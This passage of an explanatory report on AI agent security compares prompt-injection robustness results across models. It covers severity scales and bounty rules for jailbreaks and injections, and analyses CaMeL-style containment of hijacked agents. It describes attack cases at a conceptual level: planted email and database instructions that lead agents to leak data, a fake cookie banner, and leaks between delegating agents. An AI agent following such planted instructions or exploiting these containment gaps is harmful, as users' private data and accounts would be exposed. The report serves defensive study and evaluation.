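| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
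|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A simple theory would be that only the gap between the two models matters:

P(attack succeeds) = *f*(*A* − *D*)

where *A* is the attacker's general capability, *D* is the target's, and *f* rises as the attacker pulls ahead. A model attacking a copy of itself has a gap of zero, so every such pairing should give the same result. The table has four of them, and the targets resisted in 17%, 82%, 73% and 87% of scenarios. The gap alone therefore can't explain the results.

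The attacker's strength mattered, since Argon did better than the other attackers against every target. But the targets also differed for reasons unrelated to general capability. The last three rows show open models that Kurakin and colleagues describe as strong on ordinary benchmarks, yet even the weakest attacker beat them in over 90% of scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks far better than 3.6 Flash, while 3.8 Flash did about as well as 3.7. Google doesn't say what it changed between these versions.

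Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the malicious action look like a step the user's task required. It also shared findings with its copies more often and concentrated on promising attacks sooner. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill at injection correlates with general hacking skill. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the other attackers scored between 22% and 54%. But GLM-5.3, which had the second-highest score, did no better against Argon than Kimi K3, which scored much lower. There were only five attackers, and most of the evidence for the correlation comes from Argon.

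The table probably understates what a strong attacker can do. Its attackers started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini. When Argon instead started with an empty list and could add whatever worked, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack fell from 34% to 5%. Google doesn't report this test with Argon as the target.

### Results for current models

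By 2026 the attacks from the 2025 competition had become too easy for some models to resist. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Claude models resisted them so well that Anthropic switched to a newer Gray Swan test, with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI uses a different set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The table shows these results beside Google's.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Share of cases in which an attack succeeded |
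|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attacks by another copy of Argon | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

This table doesn't support a ranking of the three companies. The two Gray Swan tests use different sets of fixed attacks, while Google's attackers adapted. Google's test is also the only one in which the outside defenses were known to be off; the single figures for Opus 5 and Astra don't separate the model's own resistance from any safeguards around it. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some Claude models scored below 1% on attacks carried over from Gray Swan's arena. Argon's 34% therefore reflects the attacker's strength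 more than Gemini's rank.

The competitions also feed back into training, because Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its models. These attacks help the companies fix their models, but a good score on later tests built from similar attacks may partly reflect those fixes.

Results after 15 attempts are also a poor guide to results after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan test beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate after 100 would have been over 99%, so nobody can calculate how Opus 5 would do after 100 attempts from its results after one and 15.

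The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the result would still be consistent with an attack success rate as high as 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

In Anthropic's other results, robustness doesn't rise consistently with capability. When Mythos 5 came out in June, it had the best score yet on a Gray Swan injection test, but in Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Fable 5 is the more capable model, but the comparison doesn't show whether capability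 or security training made the difference.

Gray Swan has kept repeating its injection contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan redesigned its arena and opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants attack agents running in the software that companies ship, so the results should show how robust whole products are better than the earlier contest did with filters off.

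Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than attacking the chatbots of 2024, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best contestant on the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacker cost therefore seems to have risen in the form of skill, though Fredrikson attributed this to more complicated products as well as more robust models. He also thought that an undergraduate with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

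## How red-team findings are ranked by severity

Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition alone produced more than 62,000 successful attacks on AI agents. A company that fixed such findings in order of arrival would fix hundreds of trivial ones before some dangerous ones. Because the break-fix cycle never ends, the company might never reach the dangerous ones, so it needs a rule for what to fix first. At Microsoft, the red team finds failures and separate product teams repair them, so a severity rating also helps the product teams judge how urgent a finding is.

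### Why AI findings are hard to rate

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lessons from Microsoft's red team, the sixth of which is that harmful output is common but difficult to measure. The severity of an ordinary security flaw is fairly easy to assess. With harmful output, it is uncertain how often a prompt will work again, why it worked and what else would work, and people also disagree about what is harmful. The team therefore needs a detailed policy covering many situations before it can score anything.

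Repeating a prompt helps the team estimate how often it produces a failure. When the red team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labeled the people in the pictures by hand. Even so, a failure that happens once in 200 tries would show up in only 22% of 50-try tests.

Microsoft's red team uses language models to score simple cases, such as hate speech, but relies on human experts to judge harm in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. It has also worked with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. These guidelines sort the possible harms to the user by severity.

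An attacker may force a model to produce a harmful output, but an ordinary user may get the same output by asking an innocent question. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the second case "probably worse". The ordinary user didn't want the output and may be hurt by it, and since the failure takes no skill to trigger, many other users may run into it. There are exceptions, such as instructions for making a weapon, which are more dangerous in the hands of someone who worked to get them than in those of someone who came across them by accident.

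### Scales based on harm to a victim

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) announced a scale that rates AI flaws as critical, important, moderate or low. Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click at least once, the rating drops to important. An injection that only changes what the model writes gets no severity rating, because Microsoft assesses content separately under its responsible AI principles.

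For other flaws, the level depends on who is affected and how confidential the data is. Tampering with a model's training is rated critical if other people see or depend on the model's output, and low if only the attacker does. The rating for reconstructing records from the training data ranges from important for confidential data to low for public data. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but its scale doesn't include how often an attack works. Extracting the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is out of scope. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a security risk either, and it publishes its own system prompts.

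Google ranks findings by how much it pays for them. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in both flagship and standard products. In Google's other products, either kind of attack earns up to $10,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top reward to $30,000, and that model theft earns at most $5,000.

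Google puts model theft near the bottom of its reward list, while Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model critical. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, because a reward also reflects which reports a company wants to encourage. Still, a researcher who reported the same finding to both companies would get very different responses.

### Jailbreaks and the bounties that exclude them

Google's bounty program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems as "content-related issues", but an injection that changes someone's account still appears to qualify because of its effect. Google says the bounty exists to encourage and promptly reward reports of security flaws. It wants people to report harmful content through the product itself.

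In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying to report jailbreaks by clicking "thumbs down" on an answer. They received no acknowledgment, and the form had no place to describe the jailbreak method. They also disputed Google's view that such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix, since some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

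OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) set minimum requirements instead of publishing a severity scale. A prompt injection must hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time, and reports of other harmful actions by agents must show plausible and material harm. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and results such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine don't count. OpenAI runs private bounties for some more dangerous subjects, including biology.

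The 50% rule makes reports quick to check. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so a reviewer can reject most unreliable reports after a few tries. But the rule excludes attacks that are dangerous because they are easy to repeat. An injection that works one time in ten would hijack about 1,000 assistants if 10,000 read it.

Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks in its weapons-related bounties, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing for reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. Under its rules for ordinary security bugs, Anthropic does not reward reports too vague for it to reproduce.

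After the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed a common way to judge jailbreaks. It published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

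- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

The last two are rough measures of attacker cost. A method that took months of specialist work scores zero for availability while it is secret and the maximum once someone posts it online, so its severity can rise even if the model doesn't change.

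If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, its final rating is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw first would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous in combination with another, or produces one especially harmful result, but they may never lower it. This partly guards against a company playing down findings about its own model. But part of the score is a comparison with existing tools, and Anthropic used the same comparison to defend Fable 5 when it said that weaker public models could find the same flaws. Governments therefore have good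 reason to want someone outside the company to check how it scores that comparison.

### Reporting safeguard bypasses

In the UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, considered how to adapt software flaw reporting to AI. They call a method of getting around a model's protections a "safeguard bypass". Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, explains that the two organisations drew on the NCSC's guide to reporting software flaws and the institute's experience judging Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

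Their main advice is to have a mature process for handling security flaws before inviting reports, because otherwise the reports may not be dealt with properly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also recommend that developers first fix the weaknesses they find themselves, tell participants exactly what counts as success, and give each report an identifier and enough detail for others to reproduce the finding. They warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

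The severity of a bypass is hard to judge when nobody knows where the model will be used. A company that sells access to its model faces this problem because its customers may use the model in very different ways. Anthropic's draft partly avoids it by rating a bypass on what the attacker gains instead of where the model is running. That method works for hacking advice, but not for a wrong dose in a patient's record.

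Researchers who find a jailbreak also have trouble reporting it to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality agreements for their bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks, and that it is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

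They propose that developers publish their severity rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. Later, a central organization would receive jailbreaks, rate them and notify every affected company, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that center. CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government have its own process for collecting jailbreak reports and assessing their severity.

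### Where the standard software score falls short

Software companies usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker could reach the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much damage it could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and their data. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon may damage none of these. CVSS also rates attack complexity only as low or high, which is a poor fit for an attack that works once in 200 tries.

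Another weakness is that the score doesn't fully reflect what an AI agent can do with a flaw. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore adds to the CVSS score:

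AIVSS = [ *C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *T* ] × *M*

*C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the total for ten features, including autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 0.5 for a theoretical attack, 0.97 for a demonstrated attack and 1 for one that criminals are using. *M* is 1 with little or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. Scores below 4 are low, those from 4 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical.

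In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's login details from an earlier session and uses them for privileged actions. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and the agent's features total 8, which gives a combined score of 9.7, or critical. A strong, tested mitigation would multiply that score by 0.67, lowering it to 6.5, or medium. OWASP calls the multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their mitigations work.

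The formula is better for comparing different agents than for ranking the findings on a single one. If the features total 8 and there is no mitigation, a demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of 4 rises to 8.7, and one scored 8 rises to 9.6. Even a flaw scored 0.1 rises to 7.8, so every finding on that agent is rated high or critical. OWASP tells assessors to score the features separately for each flaw, which would spread the scores somewhat, but many of the features describe the agent rather than the flaw.

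A large increase over the CVSS score indicates that most of the danger comes from the agent's powers. If a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, for example, OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the flaw.

### Three findings and two rankings

Suppose a red team has three findings about an email assistant. The assistant is occasionally rude to impatient users, with no attacker involved. A planted email gets it to forward private data about once in 200 tries. And a jailbreak reliably gets it to reveal information about dangerous materials. An expert took weeks to find the jailbreak, but anyone could copy it.

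The team rates each finding from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most urgent. Reach is the share of the product's users who are exposed, so harm to people who don't use the product counts under impact. The first weighting gives 40% to impact, 20% each to repeatability and reach, and 10% each to the other two factors. The second lowers repeatability to 10% and raises reach to 30%.

| | Rude reply | Email leak | Reusable jailbreak |
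|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Repeatability | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Reach | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ease for the attacker | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ease of repair | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Score, first weighting** | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| **Score, second weighting** | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The jailbreak ranks first under the first weighting and the leak under the second. Shifting three percentage points of weight would have been enough to reverse them. One argument for the second weighting is that an attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more email. If 100,000 assistants read the message, a leak that works once in 200 tries produces about 500 thefts. A weighted sum handles this badly because it adds repeatability and reach, whereas the number of victims depends on multiplying them.

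Ease of repair fits poorly in a severity score. A jailbreak isn't less dangerous because it is hard to fix, and Anthropic's draft allows reviewers to raise a finding's severity when it is hard to fix. If the team reversed this row so that harder repairs scored higher, the jailbreak would come first under both weightings. A team can avoid the problem by rating severity first and considering ease of repair only when it schedules the work, where it makes sense to do quick repairs early.

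The rude reply ranks last under both weightings, but context could change that. If the user were talking about suicide, the team might raise the reply's impact score from 1 to 4, which would tie it with the email leak under the first weighting.

The published rules would treat the same three findings very differently:

| Rules | Rude reply | Email leak | Reusable jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's classification | Content issue, assessed separately | Critical if the victim needn't click, though difficulty also counts | Content issue, assessed separately |
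| Google's AI bounty | Out of scope | Up to $15,000 in a flagship product | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Out of scope | Fails the 50% rule | Out of scope; private bounties cover some subjects |
| Anthropic's draft scale | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if it helps with hacking |
| OWASP's AIVSS | Poor fit | Can be scored | Poor fit |

A bounty's scope determines which findings a company pays outsiders for, and the company may still fix the others. But a red team that used one of these scope lists to set its own priorities could overlook the jailbreak, the finding with the greatest potential for harm.

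### Whether people give the same finding the same rating

The evidence on how developers rank red-team findings is mostly indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers use different rubrics, most of them unpublished, and that a finding one company rates as top severity might barely interest another. They also say that companies dispute the severity of findings and have an incentive to understate it. Both have reported jailbreaks to companies, so they know the process well but aren't neutral. The security company Lakera similarly complains that CVSS scores depend on who assigns them, but gives no data.

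Under a formula, small disagreements between assessors can change a finding's severity rating. Suppose two assessors score a demonstrated flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 and no mitigation. If they differ by half a point on four of OWASP's ten features, their totals for the ten could be 6 and 8. The flaw would then score 8.8 (high) from the first assessor and 9.4 (critical) from the second.

Assessors may not even agree on whether an attack worked. Franco (2026) tested jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Because a single judge tends to report too many successes, Franco had three language models recheck each apparent success and counted only those that a majority confirmed. If each judge wrongly accepted 10% of failed attacks, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would wrongly accept only 2.8%. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably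 smaller. To test severity ratings directly, researchers could have people at several companies rate the same findings separately and count how often they chose the same level.

### Grouping, retesting and accepting a risk

Before ranking its findings, a team should group those with the same cause. Large collections of successful attacks often repeat a few techniques, as the PIPETTE experiments suggested, and 40 emails that exploit the same weakness need only one repair. Each group should get the severity rating of its most serious finding. OWASP warns against averaging scores, and an average could also hide a serious variant among many minor ones.

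The groups are provisional because the team often doesn't know why an attack worked. If a repair stops 30 of the 40 emails, the other 10 probably exploit something else and should go back on the list as a separate finding.

The rarer a failure was, the more tests the team needs to confirm that a repair worked. If the failure used to happen with probability *p*, the number of clean runs needed before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (less than 5%) is

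*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. For an attack that worked half the time, five runs are enough. For the email leak, the team needs about 600. If it stopped after 200 clean runs, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no leak even if the repair had done nothing. Such tests are practical only with automation, and they cover only the attacks the team already has.

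Some findings will never be fully fixed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need fixing, from abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature. For abuse risks, Google usually keeps the feature and makes it harder to exploit on a large scale. Anthropic accepts a risk of this kind by aiming to let Fable 5 find software flaws that other public models can also find, reasoning that this helps defenders more than attackers.

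Accepting a risk is reasonable when the remaining harm is small, or when a repair would do more damage than the failure. The team should record who accepted the risk, why, and what would make them reconsider. For example, if the company accepted the rare email leak while the assistant could read only newsletters, it would need to rate the leak again before giving the assistant access to payroll files.

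## CaMeL and permission limits: containing an agent that has been hijacked

An email assistant that can open payroll files is as easy to fool as one that can read only newsletters, but it can do much more damage. A serious objection to relying on repeated patching is therefore that, if a determined attacker can always fool a model, developers should put more of their effort into limiting what a fooled model can do.

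Microsoft's red team starts from the same assumption. In the seventh of their eight lessons, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input "will produce arbitrary output", and that a model given private information will reveal it. For an email assistant, this means designing it as if anyone who emails the user could choose the assistant's next action.

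Britain's NCSC took a similar position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that developers should focus on ordinary program code that restricts what the system can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

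Willison (2025) argues that a mitigation that works 99% of the time is not good enough, because the fix for SQL injection works every time when developers apply it correctly. In economic terms, a 99% defense still forces the attacker to make more attempts, but that helps little when attempts are cheap.

### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, provides the missing separation outside the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models, only one of which can use tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

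1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program, which fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and looks for the address. The program accepts nothing from it except an email address.
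4. The interpreter tags the address with a record of where it came from.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule, such as that email may go only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't know the address, it can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains hidden instructions to forward the user's tax documents. The second model may try to follow them, but it can't forward anything, and the planning model never sees them. The attacker can still get the second model to return the wrong address. Willison's original design would have sent the message there, a flaw the CaMeL researchers pointed out. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from an untrusted email, so the rule applies.

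Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the tags record both a value's sources and who may read it. When the program computes a value *v* from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the tags combine as follows:

sources(*v*) = sources(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*x*ₙ)

readers(*v*) = readers(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*x*ₙ)

A summary of two files therefore counts as coming from both, and the assistant may send it only to people who are allowed to read both.

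### What CaMeL guarantees

Outside text can affect which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a new one, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, put it. If *u* is the user's request, *d* is the outside text and *P*(*u*) is the plan, then for every possible *d*,

actions(*u*, *d*) ∈ paths(*P*(*u*))

This holds even if the attacker completely fools the second model. An attacker who keeps rewording an injection will eventually get past most filters, but rewording cannot add a step to CaMeL's plan.

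However, this protection depends on how much the plan allows. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its rules on a task in which the user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose among the tools and do almost anything without departing from the plan.

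Attackers can also exploit more sensible plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. Plans for such agents usually include a step for handling cookie banners, so the researchers hid a fake banner in an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking another model to check, did not reliably prevent such attacks. Rules are also hard to write for these agents, because a click at the same point on the screen could log the user in or delete a file.

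In other tasks, the user asks the agent to act on what outside text says. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the plan itself requires paying the attacker. CaMeL's developers treat this case as outside its scope. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in the design, one of which is that it treats whatever the user types as trusted. A user who pastes in a malicious prompt from a website would therefore give it directly to the planning model.

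The rules work only if the interpreter tracks the data correctly, and Garby and colleagues found leaks. When a secret determines whether a line of the program runs, CaMeL tags the value that the line changes, but only if the line runs. Skipping the line also reveals something about the secret. In their example, an attacker could use this to learn whether a customer's balance was above a certain amount. The rules also apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the rules can't naturally express a requirement about a whole task, such as that every security incident the agent opens must eventually be resolved or escalated. CaMeLoT checks the plan against such requirements before any tool runs.

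The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the third. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' fix is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

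### Security and usefulness in tests

CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but often with a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in a full run of AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In Garby and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL blocked the attack in all 588 runs that finished with its rules turned on.

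| Test | Tasks completed in the comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 67% (CaMeL with its rules off) | 37.5% |
| All 97 AgentDojo tasks | 61% (SecureClaw, a less rigid design) | 30% |
| 60 open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 53% (no defense) | 0% |

The banking results suggest that the rules account for much of the drop in completed tasks. They almost halved the number completed while stopping very few attacks, since only five of 622 succeeded with the rules off. But these attacks came from a fixed list. An attacker who knew the rules were off could concentrate on changing payment details, which the separation between the models doesn't protect.

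The last row comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). In all 60 of its tasks, the agent has to change its plan after reading something, such as a login requirement on a checkout page. CaMeL completed none of them because it fixes its plan in advance. AgentDojo is unrepresentative in the other direction, since only six of its 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. Real use presumably lies between the two, and CaMeL's usefulness would largely depend on the share of everyday requests that need replanning.

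Li and colleagues concluded that safety training may be more practical than CaMeL. MetaSecAlign, which relies on such training, completed 55% of their tasks, and attacks against it succeeded 9% of the time. But the attacks used a standard template, and MetaSecAlign had already failed against adaptive search. The results are good evidence that CaMeL is too rigid for open-ended work, but they don't show that training is secure enough to replace it.

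Adaptive tests of defenses outside the model are still rare. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results in which 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded against one such defense. The paper leaves a similar test of CaMeL for future work.

CaMeL's restrictions reduce task completion less for stronger models. On industrial tasks shared among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Their repair for teams of agents lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. In a separate test with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no protection to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent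 and zero with the repair. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test provides no evidence on whether CaMeL would help it against stronger attackers.

Foerster and colleagues report that, for agents that use a computer, CaMeL kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when it was allowed five plans per task and a task counted as completed if any plan worked. With one plan, the figure was 28%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. FIDES, a similar design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), used about 30 times as many because it calls the planning model again at every step. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies the same ideas to web browsing, estimates that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with protection and $0.17 to $0.66 without it, depending on the model. The user pays the extra cost on every task, including the great majority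 that no one attacks.

### Simpler limits

Developers can limit an agent's powers without rebuilding it. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. David C recommends a stricter form of this, where an agent that reads someone's text temporarily has no more power than that person would. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't open the user's files, because the user wouldn't let a stranger open them. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

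A less restrictive rule is to avoid giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out all at once, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads strangers' email and the user's files can't leak the files if it has no way to send anything. It could still summarize the inbox, but it couldn't reply to messages. Developers also have to block indirect routes, such as web links.

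Requiring confirmation lets the agent keep more of its abilities and makes the user decide. OpenAI gave similar advice to Atlas users, and its later models ask before many purchases and messages. But users may tire of approving dozens of harmless requests and stop reading them. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Frequent confirmations also defeat much of the purpose of an agent, which is to work unattended.

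Companies can also reserve stricter limits for the people most at risk. In June, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection against prompt injection* that OpenAI was introducing Lockdown Mode for the small set of users who might need it. Other users avoid the inconvenience of stricter limits but still rely on the model's training and the standard safeguards.

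### Why patching is still needed

Defenders of the break-fix cycle can reply that these designs remove the powers that make general-purpose agents valuable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted in Willison (2025), openly accepts this trade-off and says its designs deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defenses, found that most can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. A company that wants to sell an agent for such tasks has to make the model itself harder to fool.

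Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. A rule that treats everyone in the user's address book as trusted fails if an attacker takes over a colleague's account. If nobody is trusted, the user constantly has to approve requests. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules, and admits he has trouble with them himself despite two decades of work on application security.

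Permission limits do almost nothing to prevent jailbreaks in a chat. If a user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, the harm is in the text, and the model needs no permission except to answer. CaMeL treats the user as trusted. Companies therefore still need training, classifiers and account bans to stop jailbreaks, however well they restrict their agents.

For agents, patching and permission limits affect different parts of the attacker's calculation. An attack is worth attempting when

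*pV* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker and *C* is the cost of the attempt. Patching lowers *p* and can raise *C*, while permission limits mainly lower *V*. If patching cut *p* to a tenth and a spending limit cut *V* to a tenth, the attacker's expected gain would fall to a hundredth.

Each approach also covers some of the other's weaknesses. The attacks that CaMeL doesn't stop, such as the fake cookie banner, depend on deceiving the model that reads untrusted content, so training that model to resist deception makes them harder. In turn, a blocked tool call can alert the company to an attacker who is still refining an injection, which is why David C recommends logging such failures.

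The restrictions need red teaming too, as the leaks in CaMeL's interpreter and the failure between agents showed. These faults are in ordinary software, so a repair can sometimes remove a whole class of attack. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that it tracks data correctly. Their agent could approve some uses of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with CaMeL's rules on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had asked the agent to act on.

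## What an attack costs: timed tests and money figures compared

The UK AI Security Institute measures attacker effort directly, by timing its own experts as they try to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in the older model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the newer one.

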